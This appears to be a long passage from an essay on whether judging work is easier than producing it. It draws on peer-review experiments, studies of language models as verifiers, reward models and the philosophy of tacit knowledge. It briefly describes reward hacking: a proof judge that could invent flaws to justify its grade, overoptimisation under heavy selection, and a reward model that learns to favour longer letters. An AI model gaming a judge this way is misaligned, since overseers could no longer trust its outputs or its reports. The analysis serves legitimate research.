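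The committees still agreed more often than chance would predict, since a paper that one accepted was about twice as likely as a random paper to be accepted by the other. That may be a good result for 12 hours of reviewing, compared with 1,000 hours spent producing the paper. But about half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again.

NeurIPS had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, with similar results. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who had chaired that conference, revisited the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of 166 papers, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 were accepted by both.

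To find out why, they split each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that reviewers in general see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After they corrected for harshness, the shared part and the particular part were almost equal, with variances of 1.28 and 1.27, so about half the variation in the corrected scores reflected opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

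Agreement wouldn't prove that the reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references, so they compared the reviewers' scores with how often other researchers later cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

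The reviewers' scores were of little use for telling which of the good papers would matter. Citations are a crude measure of quality, though, and the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which tends to weaken a correlation. Reviewers did slightly better when the form asked them directly about a paper's potential impact, with a correlation of 0.16, but the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

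### Errors that researchers planted

A more direct way to test judges is to put known errors into a piece of work and count how many they find. William Baxt and colleagues did this in 1998 with reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They wrote up a fictitious drug trial with 10 major errors and 13 minor ones, and 203 reviewers sent back reviews.

The reviewers found about a third of the major errors overall. Those who recommended rejection found 39% on average, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

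In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger study, run at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They sent reviewers up to three papers with nine major errors in each. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers had training between papers, but it made little difference.

These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But that can't explain the worst results, because in both studies the reviewers who were willing to accept a paper found the fewest errors.

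### Ideas before and after the work

Reviewers sometimes have to judge a plan before anyone has carried it out. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated research ideas about language models without knowing where the ideas came from. They rated those written by an AI system as more novel than those written by human researchers.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, a follow-up in 2025, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned at random, some from the AI system and some from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts then reviewed without knowing whose idea it was. Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The AI system's ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human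 ideas scored higher.

The second round of scores was also a matter of opinion, so it was subject to the noise found in the NeurIPS experiments. But noise alone would affect both groups alike. The more likely explanation is that the AI system's proposals had weaknesses that reviewers could see only after somebody ran the experiments. Judging a proposal took far less time than carrying it out, but the reviewers were partly judging how good it sounded.

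### Experts reviewing AI output

Two studies from 2026 asked experts to judge the output of AI systems. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, and marked how far they agreed with each.

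The researchers had replaced some of the AI judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off. They kept only the errors that a rater could detect from the video, which left 26. The raters knew that the AI judge could be wrong, but they didn't know that anyone had changed its scores. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which covered almost the whole scale.

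When errors are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 10% can make most of the raters' objections mistaken. If 50 out of 1,000 scores were wrong, raters with these rates would flag 22 of the wrong scores and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken.

The raters didn't always act on the problems they noticed, either. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI judge's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was right.

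In all of these cases, the raters were looking for errors in somebody else's assessment and could see exactly which score they were checking. They had less help when they watched the videos on their own. One video about cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

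The other study is *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Six AI models planned a study of which lung-cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Some of the models had an added package of research instructions and some did not. Two experts rated 21 of the results from 1 to 7, without knowing which were produced with the instructions.

The two experts' ratings of overall quality showed no agreement. Yao and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of −0.15, on a measure that is 1 if judges give identical ratings and around 0 if their ratings don't track the same differences. On average, the experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points, more than the 0.39 points by which the instructions seemed to improve quality.

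The experts were not necessarily guessing. A difference of 0.67 on a seven-point scale is modest, and the correlation can turn negative when the outputs are all about equally good, because there is little for the judges to agree about. The study was also very small, and its authors work for the company whose instructions they tested. Still, it shows that two experts may not be enough to detect a small improvement in competent-looking work.

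The results for one model, Kimi K2.6, fit Wentworth's argument about expertise. Reviewers who had some biomedical background but weren't specialists rated its outputs 1.68 points higher when it had the instructions, while the experts saw no improvement. Yao and colleagues suggest that the instructions made the outputs more readable and better organised without fixing problems that only an expert would notice. This comparison rests on three outputs, so at best it illustrates the argument.

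### Which kinds of judging people do well

People are fairly good at choosing the better of two outputs when the outputs differ a lot. Cortes and Lawrence's model can be used to make rough estimates of how often they succeed. A reviewer's general harshness lowers both scores equally, so only their opinions of the particular papers can make them disagree with other reviewers about which is better. If the model is right, a single reviewer would choose the paper that reviewers in general prefer about 92% of the time when the two are two standard deviations apart in shared quality. That falls to 64% for papers half a standard deviation apart, and is about 75% for two papers picked at random. These figures measure agreement with other reviewers, who may all be wrong.

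People are probably best at confirming a flaw that somebody else has pointed out, but there is less evidence for this here. It comes from cases like Christiano's missing consideration and the software attacks that laypeople could recognise after an explanation. None of the peer-review experiments tested it. EduPanel came closest to doing so, but nobody had told its raters which scores to doubt, and they missed more than half of the wrong ones.

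People are bad at finding flaws unaided. Trained reviewers with an interest in the subject found about a third of the major errors in papers that contained nine or ten. That is often enough to reject bad work, because one serious flaw is sufficient grounds. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of spotting each of nine errors, they would find at least one 95% of the time. In Baxt's study, however, 82 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation did not recommend rejecting the paper.

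Certifying that work has no serious flaws is much harder. On the same assumptions, three reviewers working separately would together find all nine errors less than 2% of the time. If the author corrected every error the reviewers reported, the paper would still contain about three major errors on average.

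## Do language models judge answers better than they write them?

Researchers can compare judging with producing more directly in a language model than in a person. They can have a model answer the same question a hundred times, have it grade every answer, and check both against an answer key. The *generation-verification gap* is how much better a model judges answers than it writes them. Researchers measure this gap in different ways, and the choice of measure can change the result.

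### Defining the gap

Suppose a model writes N answers to a question and a judge, which may be the same model, keeps the one it rates highest. Let q be the true quality of an answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gap is then

gap = E[q(chosen answer)] − E[q(single answer)]

where E means the average over many questions and attempts. If a model is right 40% of the time when it answers once, and 55% of the time when it picks from 16 of its own answers, the gap is 15 percentage points. A judge that picks at random produces a gap of zero, and one that prefers bad answers produces a negative gap. The gap is also zero if all N answers are the same, however good the judge is.

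*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly more general version, in which the judge's scores can also be used to filter or reweight the answers. It also reports a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

### The same judge on easy and hard questions

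Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. This is what happens to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 30% of the time, and to 1,000 answers on harder questions where it is right 1% of the time:

| | Right 30% of the time | Right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 240 of 300 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 140 of 700 | 198 of 990 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 63% | 4% |

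The judge is equally accurate in both cases. When it accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise fourfold (80/20), from 3:7 to 12:7 on the easier questions but only from 1:99 to 4:99 on the harder ones. Drawing more answers until the judge accepts one doesn't help, since the accepted answer to a harder question will still be right only about 4% of the time. For even half of the accepted answers to those questions to be right, the judge could accept no more than about 0.8% of the wrong ones. So a judge that works well on exercises the model often solves may be nearly useless on problems the model rarely solves.

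Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement in accuracy from this kind of filtering the *verifier gain*. Here it is 33 points in the first case and 3 in the second. They tested whether it predicts real improvement on 144 pairings of a solver model and a judge model. The solver tried again until the judge accepted an answer or it reached a limit on attempts. The verifier gain predicted the real improvement better with a limit of ten attempts than with three.

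### Picking the best of N with a noisy judge

A judge can also rank outputs that vary in quality, such as letters and summaries. Keeping the top-ranked output (*best-of-N selection*) helps more when the judge's scores track true quality more closely.

Measure the true quality G and the judge's score P in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that both follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then

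G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is the part of the quality that the judge's score doesn't reflect. The judge picks the output with the highest P. Because Z is independent of P, this choice favours neither high nor low values of Z, so Z averages zero in the chosen output. That leaves

expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution).

The best of 16 draws is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality gains about 0.88 standard deviations. An output that good is better than about 81% of what the model writes.

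| Outputs (N) | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

A perfect judge would gain almost as much from three outputs (0.85) as this judge gains from 16. For this judge to gain as much as a perfect judge does from 16 outputs, the model would have to write nearly 3,000.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves this formula and reports where it fails. In one experiment, a judge that looked only at the surface of small programs had a correlation of about 0.5 with how well they ran. At N = 4,096 its choices were worth only 32% as much as a perfect judge's, well below what the formula predicts. Language models judging real code had a correlation of just 0.12, yet at N = 32 their choices were worth 74% as much as a perfect judge's. Part of that 74% is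 quality the programs had before any selection. Best-of-N selection also uses only the top of the ranking, so a judge that recognises the best outputs can choose well even if it scores the rest badly. Reddy M and Karmakar then used a rank-based correlation and the real distribution of quality, and their predictions for these judges had a median error of about 4%.

The formula also implies that more selection always helps, though by less and less. In practice, heavy selection can make the outputs worse, which is one form of overoptimisation.

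### Three kinds of gap

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of gap between judging and producing that researchers often discuss as one. A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A *computational* gap exists where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, as in sudoku. An *aesthetic* gap exists where one can recognise quality that one can't match. For example, earlier work by Davidson found that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own.

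An AI-drafted letter to a patient could show all three, in the date for removing the cast, the arithmetic behind a dose and the tone. The date and the arithmetic have clear right answers, so they are easier to measure than the tone. With facts, such as the date, researchers can also trace a model's ability to particular sentences in its training data.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

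Outsiders can't tell how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They prepared ten sentences stating each fact and trained eight open models on them. Four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) each supplied one model with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. During training, the researchers asked each model to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to reject false pairings. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

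All eight models improved at judging answers before they improved at producing them. At some stages a model could reliably confirm a fact that it almost never produced when asked. More training usually closed the gap, although the smallest Phi-4 model had a gap throughout. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so developers can't detect the gap by watching the loss.

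The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models.

In a third experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give each question a new answer. The models soon produced the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked about each answer separately, they confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It probably arose because no training sentence said the old answer was now wrong. News reports often leave out the same information. For example, a report that a company has a new chief executive may not say that the old one no longer holds the job.

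They looked for similar patterns in two families of commercial models from early 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3. The questions were about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The press covers the index heavily, basketball scores less and lottery numbers very little. Where coverage was thin, the models could neither produce nor judge the answers. With more coverage they could judge but not produce them, and with still more they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

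Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it has an even chance of giving the right one. If they ask it separately whether each of their scores is right, and the errors are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both scores or neither.

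The models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. When asked about weekly music charts, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Longer reasoning barely changed how often the models produced the right answer. In GPT 5.4 it raised acceptance of correct statements from 82% to 90%, but rejection of false ones fell from 64% to 61%.

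For the commercial models, Davidson and colleagues report the gap as accuracy at judging minus accuracy at producing. This number can mislead, because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the open ones. The smallest GPT 5.4 model produced no right answers and judged 39% of statements correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet its 39-point gap was the largest in either family at the low reasoning setting. Davidson and colleagues define a version of the gap that subtracts the score expected from guessing, but they don't use it to compare model sizes. Their finding that the gap widens in smaller models is therefore weak evidence that small models are useful judges. The results for the invented facts are more convincing, because judging rose well above chance while producing was still near zero.

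Song and colleagues had found almost no gap between judging and writing answers to factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own judgement added less than one percentage point. Davidson and colleagues suggest that by then the models had seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. But the model still got most questions wrong, so this explanation would require nearly every fact to be either well learned or not learned at all.

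The results may also differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on false statements that somebody else had made up, while Song and colleagues tested them on their own mistakes. A model that answers "London" because its training made that answer likely may well accept "London" when asked to check it. If so, models could be fairly good at settling disputes like Alice and Bob's but still gain little from checking their own recall.

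### Checking calculations

A judge can do more with mathematics, because a model can rework the steps even if it produced the answer itself. Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each problem and then grade them. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from their own grades, but medium and large models benefited when they reasoned before grading. With some ways of asking for grades, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing used in the model's initial training. In experiments with separate writers and judges, stronger judges widened the gap and stronger writers narrowed it, presumably because their mistakes were subtler.

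Most models gained nothing from grading their own answers to four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though sudoku solutions should be easy to check. Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters solved 2% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own grades didn't raise that. The version with 72 billion parameters solved 9%, and filtering raised this to 26%. A task that is easy to check in the sense of complexity theory still requires a judge that can carry out the check. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudoku grids.

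When models in Song and colleagues' experiments trained repeatedly on the answers they had approved, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, and when the researchers drew many answers per question, fewer questions had a right one among them. The models may have been discarding answers that were right but unusual.

Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and larger when the judge came from a different model family. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by closely related models.

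A model can judge well and still show a small gap, because a second look adds less if the model already checked its answer while writing it. Models trained to reason step by step often do this. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

A judge from another model family isn't fully independent either. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false share-index values 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

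### Why training a judge first can help

Developers can skip the reward model used in the backflip experiments and directly train the system to make the outputs people preferred more likely. Using a reward model usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices used to train it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both routes lead to the same result under idealised conditions. It then compares them on writing summaries, using the same starting model, preference data and training algorithm, and the longer route still did better. In one set of tests, GPT-4o preferred the longer route's summaries 10–12 percentage points more often, and the gap stayed about the same with less preference data.

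Their explanation is that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them, so training the judge takes fewer examples. The second stage then only has to search among writers that some simple judge would rate highly, a much smaller set than all possible writers. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the writer selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the writer.

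If this explanation is right, the longer route's advantage should vanish when judging is as complicated as writing. Two experiments tested this. The first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing nearly as simple as judging, and the longer route gained about one point at most. The second scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A judge has to know the reference to apply that standard, and a writer who knows it can copy it. The longer route gained nothing in this experiment.

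These results fit the explanation, and Swamy and colleagues also give evidence against five alternatives. The two-word test is weaker than the other because such short summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the word-matching test, further direct training still raised scores slightly, so there was still room to improve. Another model did most of the judging, so the experiments are better evidence of how a system comes to satisfy a given judge than of whether people like the summaries.

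### The "generative AI paradox" and failed self-correction

Some well-known results seemed to show that language models write answers better than they judge them. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can produce expert-looking work without understanding it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten, at least one model beat people at writing responses but did worse than people at picking the right response from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

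The paradox is about how models compare with people. West and colleagues hypothesised that a person who wrote as well as the model would be better than the model at recognising good answers. That can be true even if the model judges better than it writes. But the 19% figure shows that a model can write fluent summaries and still judge them poorly, and that a test with easy wrong options can hide this.

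*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them and trying again without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. Earlier studies had reported improvements, but they used the answer key to stop the model from changing answers that were already right.

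The base rates explain part of this failure. In a sample of 200 questions, GPT-4's first answers were right on 191 and wrong on nine, so revising them could introduce far more errors than it could fix. Self-correction also requires more than judging, because the model has to find the wrong answers, replace them with right ones and leave the others alone. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote among nine answers from GPT-3.5 did better (88.2%) than a debate between copies of the model that produced nine answers in total (83.0%).

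Newer models do more useful checking. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible error, such as a contradiction, from those where the model goes back over a step without an obvious error. Ordinary language models rarely made the second kind, but models trained for reasoning did so consistently. The study counted only attempts that ended in a correct answer, so it doesn't show how often such corrections do harm.

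Asking a model to revise a finished answer can still fail. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people on matched revision tasks. On questions with right answers, the models' revisions behaved like fresh attempts. On subjective tasks, revision made their outputs less varied. According to the study, a prompt to reconsider gives the model no new information.

Training can make self-checking more reliable. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model writing mathematical proofs tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws. The researchers had trained that judge on proofs graded by mathematicians. But a judge rewarded only for giving the right grade could invent a flaw to justify it, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. They found that models learned to check reported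 flaws more easily than to find flaws from scratch.

They then rewarded the writer both for good proofs and for assessing them honestly. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned the most, but the writer could also earn something by admitting a flaw. After this training, the model's proofs improved as it reviewed and rewrote them. Much of the evidence for the improvement comes from the project's own judge, which might miss the same errors as the writer, but mathematicians graded the final proofs for competition problems. Using a lot of computing power to write and check proofs, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

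## Why can experts recognise good work they cannot define?

A hospital has no answer key for letters to patients, so it relies on a physician who can recognise a good letter but can't state the rule she follows. She may be guessing, or she may not have tried hard enough to write the rule down, but philosophers have debated other explanations since the 1940s.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing *how* to do something, such as play chess. He argued against the view that knowing how is just knowing facts. On that view, the physician's skill would consist of knowing facts about good letters.

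Ryle's best-known argument is that this view leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a reconstruction with three premises:

1. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use their knowledge of a fact, people have to bring that fact to mind.

Suppose the physician judges a letter. She uses her knowledge of how to judge letters (premise 1), which is knowledge of some fact (premise 2), perhaps that a good letter answers the patient's question first. So she has to bring that fact to mind (premise 3). But bringing a fact to mind is also something she does, so she has to use her knowledge of how to do that. This is knowledge of another fact, which she must also bring to mind, and so on without end, so she would never judge the letter. Since people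 do judge letters, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected premise 2.

In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point with the example of an instruction manual. Following a manual takes skills, such as using a screwdriver, and if every skill required its own instructions, nobody could start.

Defenders of the view that Ryle attacked usually reject premise 3 instead. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that people leaving a room turn the doorknob automatically. They use their knowledge that turning it opens the door without putting that knowledge into words, even in their heads. So skill could consist of knowing facts, provided people can use the facts without thinking about them. Some scholars believe Ryle only meant to show that people can act on what they know without consulting it first. Ginet's objection doesn't refute this weaker conclusion, which is enough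 to answer a manager who thinks that judgement without a stated rule must be guesswork.

Ryle also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a rule that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts the rule but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and a further rule about applying the first one doesn't help. Written guidelines have a similar limit. A reviewer told to reject letters that alarm patients needlessly still has to recognise which letters do, and a definition of "needlessly" would give the reviewer more words to apply.

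### Knowing more than we can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) tries to explain why some knowledge is hard to put into words. People who can ride a bicycle know how to keep their balance, but they may have no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they do it.

Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Batsmen have *focal* awareness of the ball and *subsidiary* awareness of the bat, whose feel they rely on. If they look at the bat, they miss the stroke. We can say what we are attending to, but we know the things we rely on mainly through what they contribute to the whole. Attending to them directly can destroy that contribution. For example, someone who repeats "table" twenty times while concentrating on their lips and tongue will find that it stops meaning anything.

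Polanyi thinks recognition works in the same way. Any description of a friend's face would fit millions of other people, yet we can pick out the friend at a glance. British police at the time assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the resulting picture was only one clue among others. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but this knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it to patients.

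In his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi turned the idea into a slogan, "we can know more than we can tell". According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, the idea led him to explore connoisseurship, the fine judgement that people such as wine tasters get only from long practice.

People can also be wrong about what they are relying on. In an experiment that Polanyi describes, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which syllables came before a shock.

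Polanyi doesn't claim that such knowledge has to stay hidden. Studies of movement can show what a cyclist's muscles do. But the cyclist could ride before anyone did the study, and nobody learns to ride by practising the movements one at a time. Teachers often give examples instead, and the pupil has to work out what the examples have in common. A reward model has to infer a pattern from the physician's choices in the same way, and it can infer the wrong one, for example by learning to score longer letters higher.

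### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, revived the view Ryle had attacked. Part of their argument is grammatical. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means that Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same structure, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers the question of how she could swim. More exactly, there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way she could swim.

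An obvious objection is that someone could know this fact and still be unable to swim. If an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too," the beginner now knows of a way to swim but would still fail a swimming test. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view usually reply that swimmers know the same fact in a different, practical way. Critics find this reply obscure or circular, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem. Others doubt that English grammar is a good guide, because Russian has a verb for knowing how that never introduces a question or a "that" clause.

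This dispute matters less than one might expect to somebody who wants to extract the physician's expertise. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, the physician may be able to express what she knows only by pointing at a letter and saying "like this". Both sides agree that hearing that wouldn't give anyone her skill.

They would differ more about what to try next. If the physician's skill is knowledge of a fact, a better way of representing that fact may help. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the system can already carry out. If Ryle is right, further statements may add nothing, and the learner needs practice and correction. In either case it makes sense to collect the physician's judgements of actual letters as well as her account of how she makes them.

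### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the term covers several different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe but happen not to.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. Individuals acquire it by taking part.

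Collins's study of laser builders in the early 1970s shows how much can go unsaid. Several laboratories were trying to copy a new type of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that the journals had very good information about how to build one, but nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory that already had a working laser. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

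This knowledge was relational, since a sentence is enough to pass it on. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, gives reasons why nobody writes that sentence. Scientists may want to keep their tricks secret, or the journal may not have space. An expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told something, and the newcomer may not know to ask. The expert may also do something important out of habit, without knowing that it matters.

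With enough time and effort, people could write down all relational knowledge. Scientists could in principle describe much somatic knowledge too, although reading the description wouldn't teach anyone to ride a bicycle. People disagree most about collective knowledge. Some expect the physics and chemistry of the brain to explain every human ability one day, while others think that abilities like language are irreducibly social. But a machine can acquire knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. Language models learned to write idiomatic sentences from examples, so they have picked up at least some collective knowledge.

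The physician's letters draw on both relational and collective knowledge. If the clinic doesn't remove casts on Fridays, whoever drafts the letters only needs to be told. But whether a mention of a patient's weight is tactful depends on how people currently talk about weight, so a written rule could soon be out of date.

The laser builders could recognise good work without knowing what they had done right, because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins then studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. But these physicists couldn't agree on whether a detector worked, because they were still arguing about whether a working detector should detect anything.

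### Does judging require being able to do?

Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and could discuss their field over lunch, but couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. Collins and Robert Evans use the term *interactional expertise* for fluency in a specialist language that someone acquires by talking with the specialists, without doing their work. They call the ability to do the work *contributory expertise*. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in a similar position to Collins.

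*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports two tests of this expertise. In the first, a physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists tried to identify Collins from the answers. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the real physicist.

This shows that Collins could explain the physics well enough to pass for a specialist. It doesn't show that Collins could judge other people's work. A second test, run after Collins had drifted away from the field, gives more direct evidence. It had eight questions, such as what noise a detector avoids by being underground. Several groups answered them, and several groups, including Collins, marked the shuffled answers on a scale from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"). The highest possible total was therefore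 32:

| Who answered | Marked by 4 specialists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

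Collins separated the specialists from everyone else about as clearly as the specialists did. So someone could judge these answers well without being able to do the physics, at least when the questions asked for explanations and not calculations. The social scientists who knew Collins's work were also better at marking answers than you would expect from their own group's score of 17. But the other social scientists gave everybody about the same score, and when two physicists from unrelated specialties marked the answers later, one of them did little better.

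A few people marking eight questions can't settle the matter, but Collins's mistakes are informative. Collins marked the specialists down for their answers about underground detectors, believing that the main reason for going underground was to escape the effects of wind on the surrounding air. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins also gave the highest marks to Collins's own answers, despite marking them four months later and recognising only two. Judging this work didn't require the skill to do it, but it did require up-to-date knowledge that Collins could get only from regular contact with the people who did it.

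Specialists also judge work partly by who produced it. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had been discredited, published a paper with a new claim. When Collins asked physicists about it, none had read it, because they no longer found Weber credible. To an outsider the paper looked like a possible Nobel-winning contribution, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening on a server for physics papers. Knowing an author's reputation saves specialists a lot of reading, but it could also lead them to dismiss a good paper by someone they distrust. It would help little with an AI-drafted letter whose quality varies from one sentence to the next.

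### How fire commanders recognise what to do

Psychologists have studied expert recognition more closely. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. The commanders described difficult incidents from start to finish, and the researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently.

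The researchers had expected the commanders to compare options, but the commanders did so at only 18 of the 156 decision points. At 127, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do, without considering an alternative. At the other 11, the situation was unfamiliar and they had to work out a new plan. Many commanders didn't feel that they had made decisions at all, and the researchers sometimes had to suggest alternatives to them.

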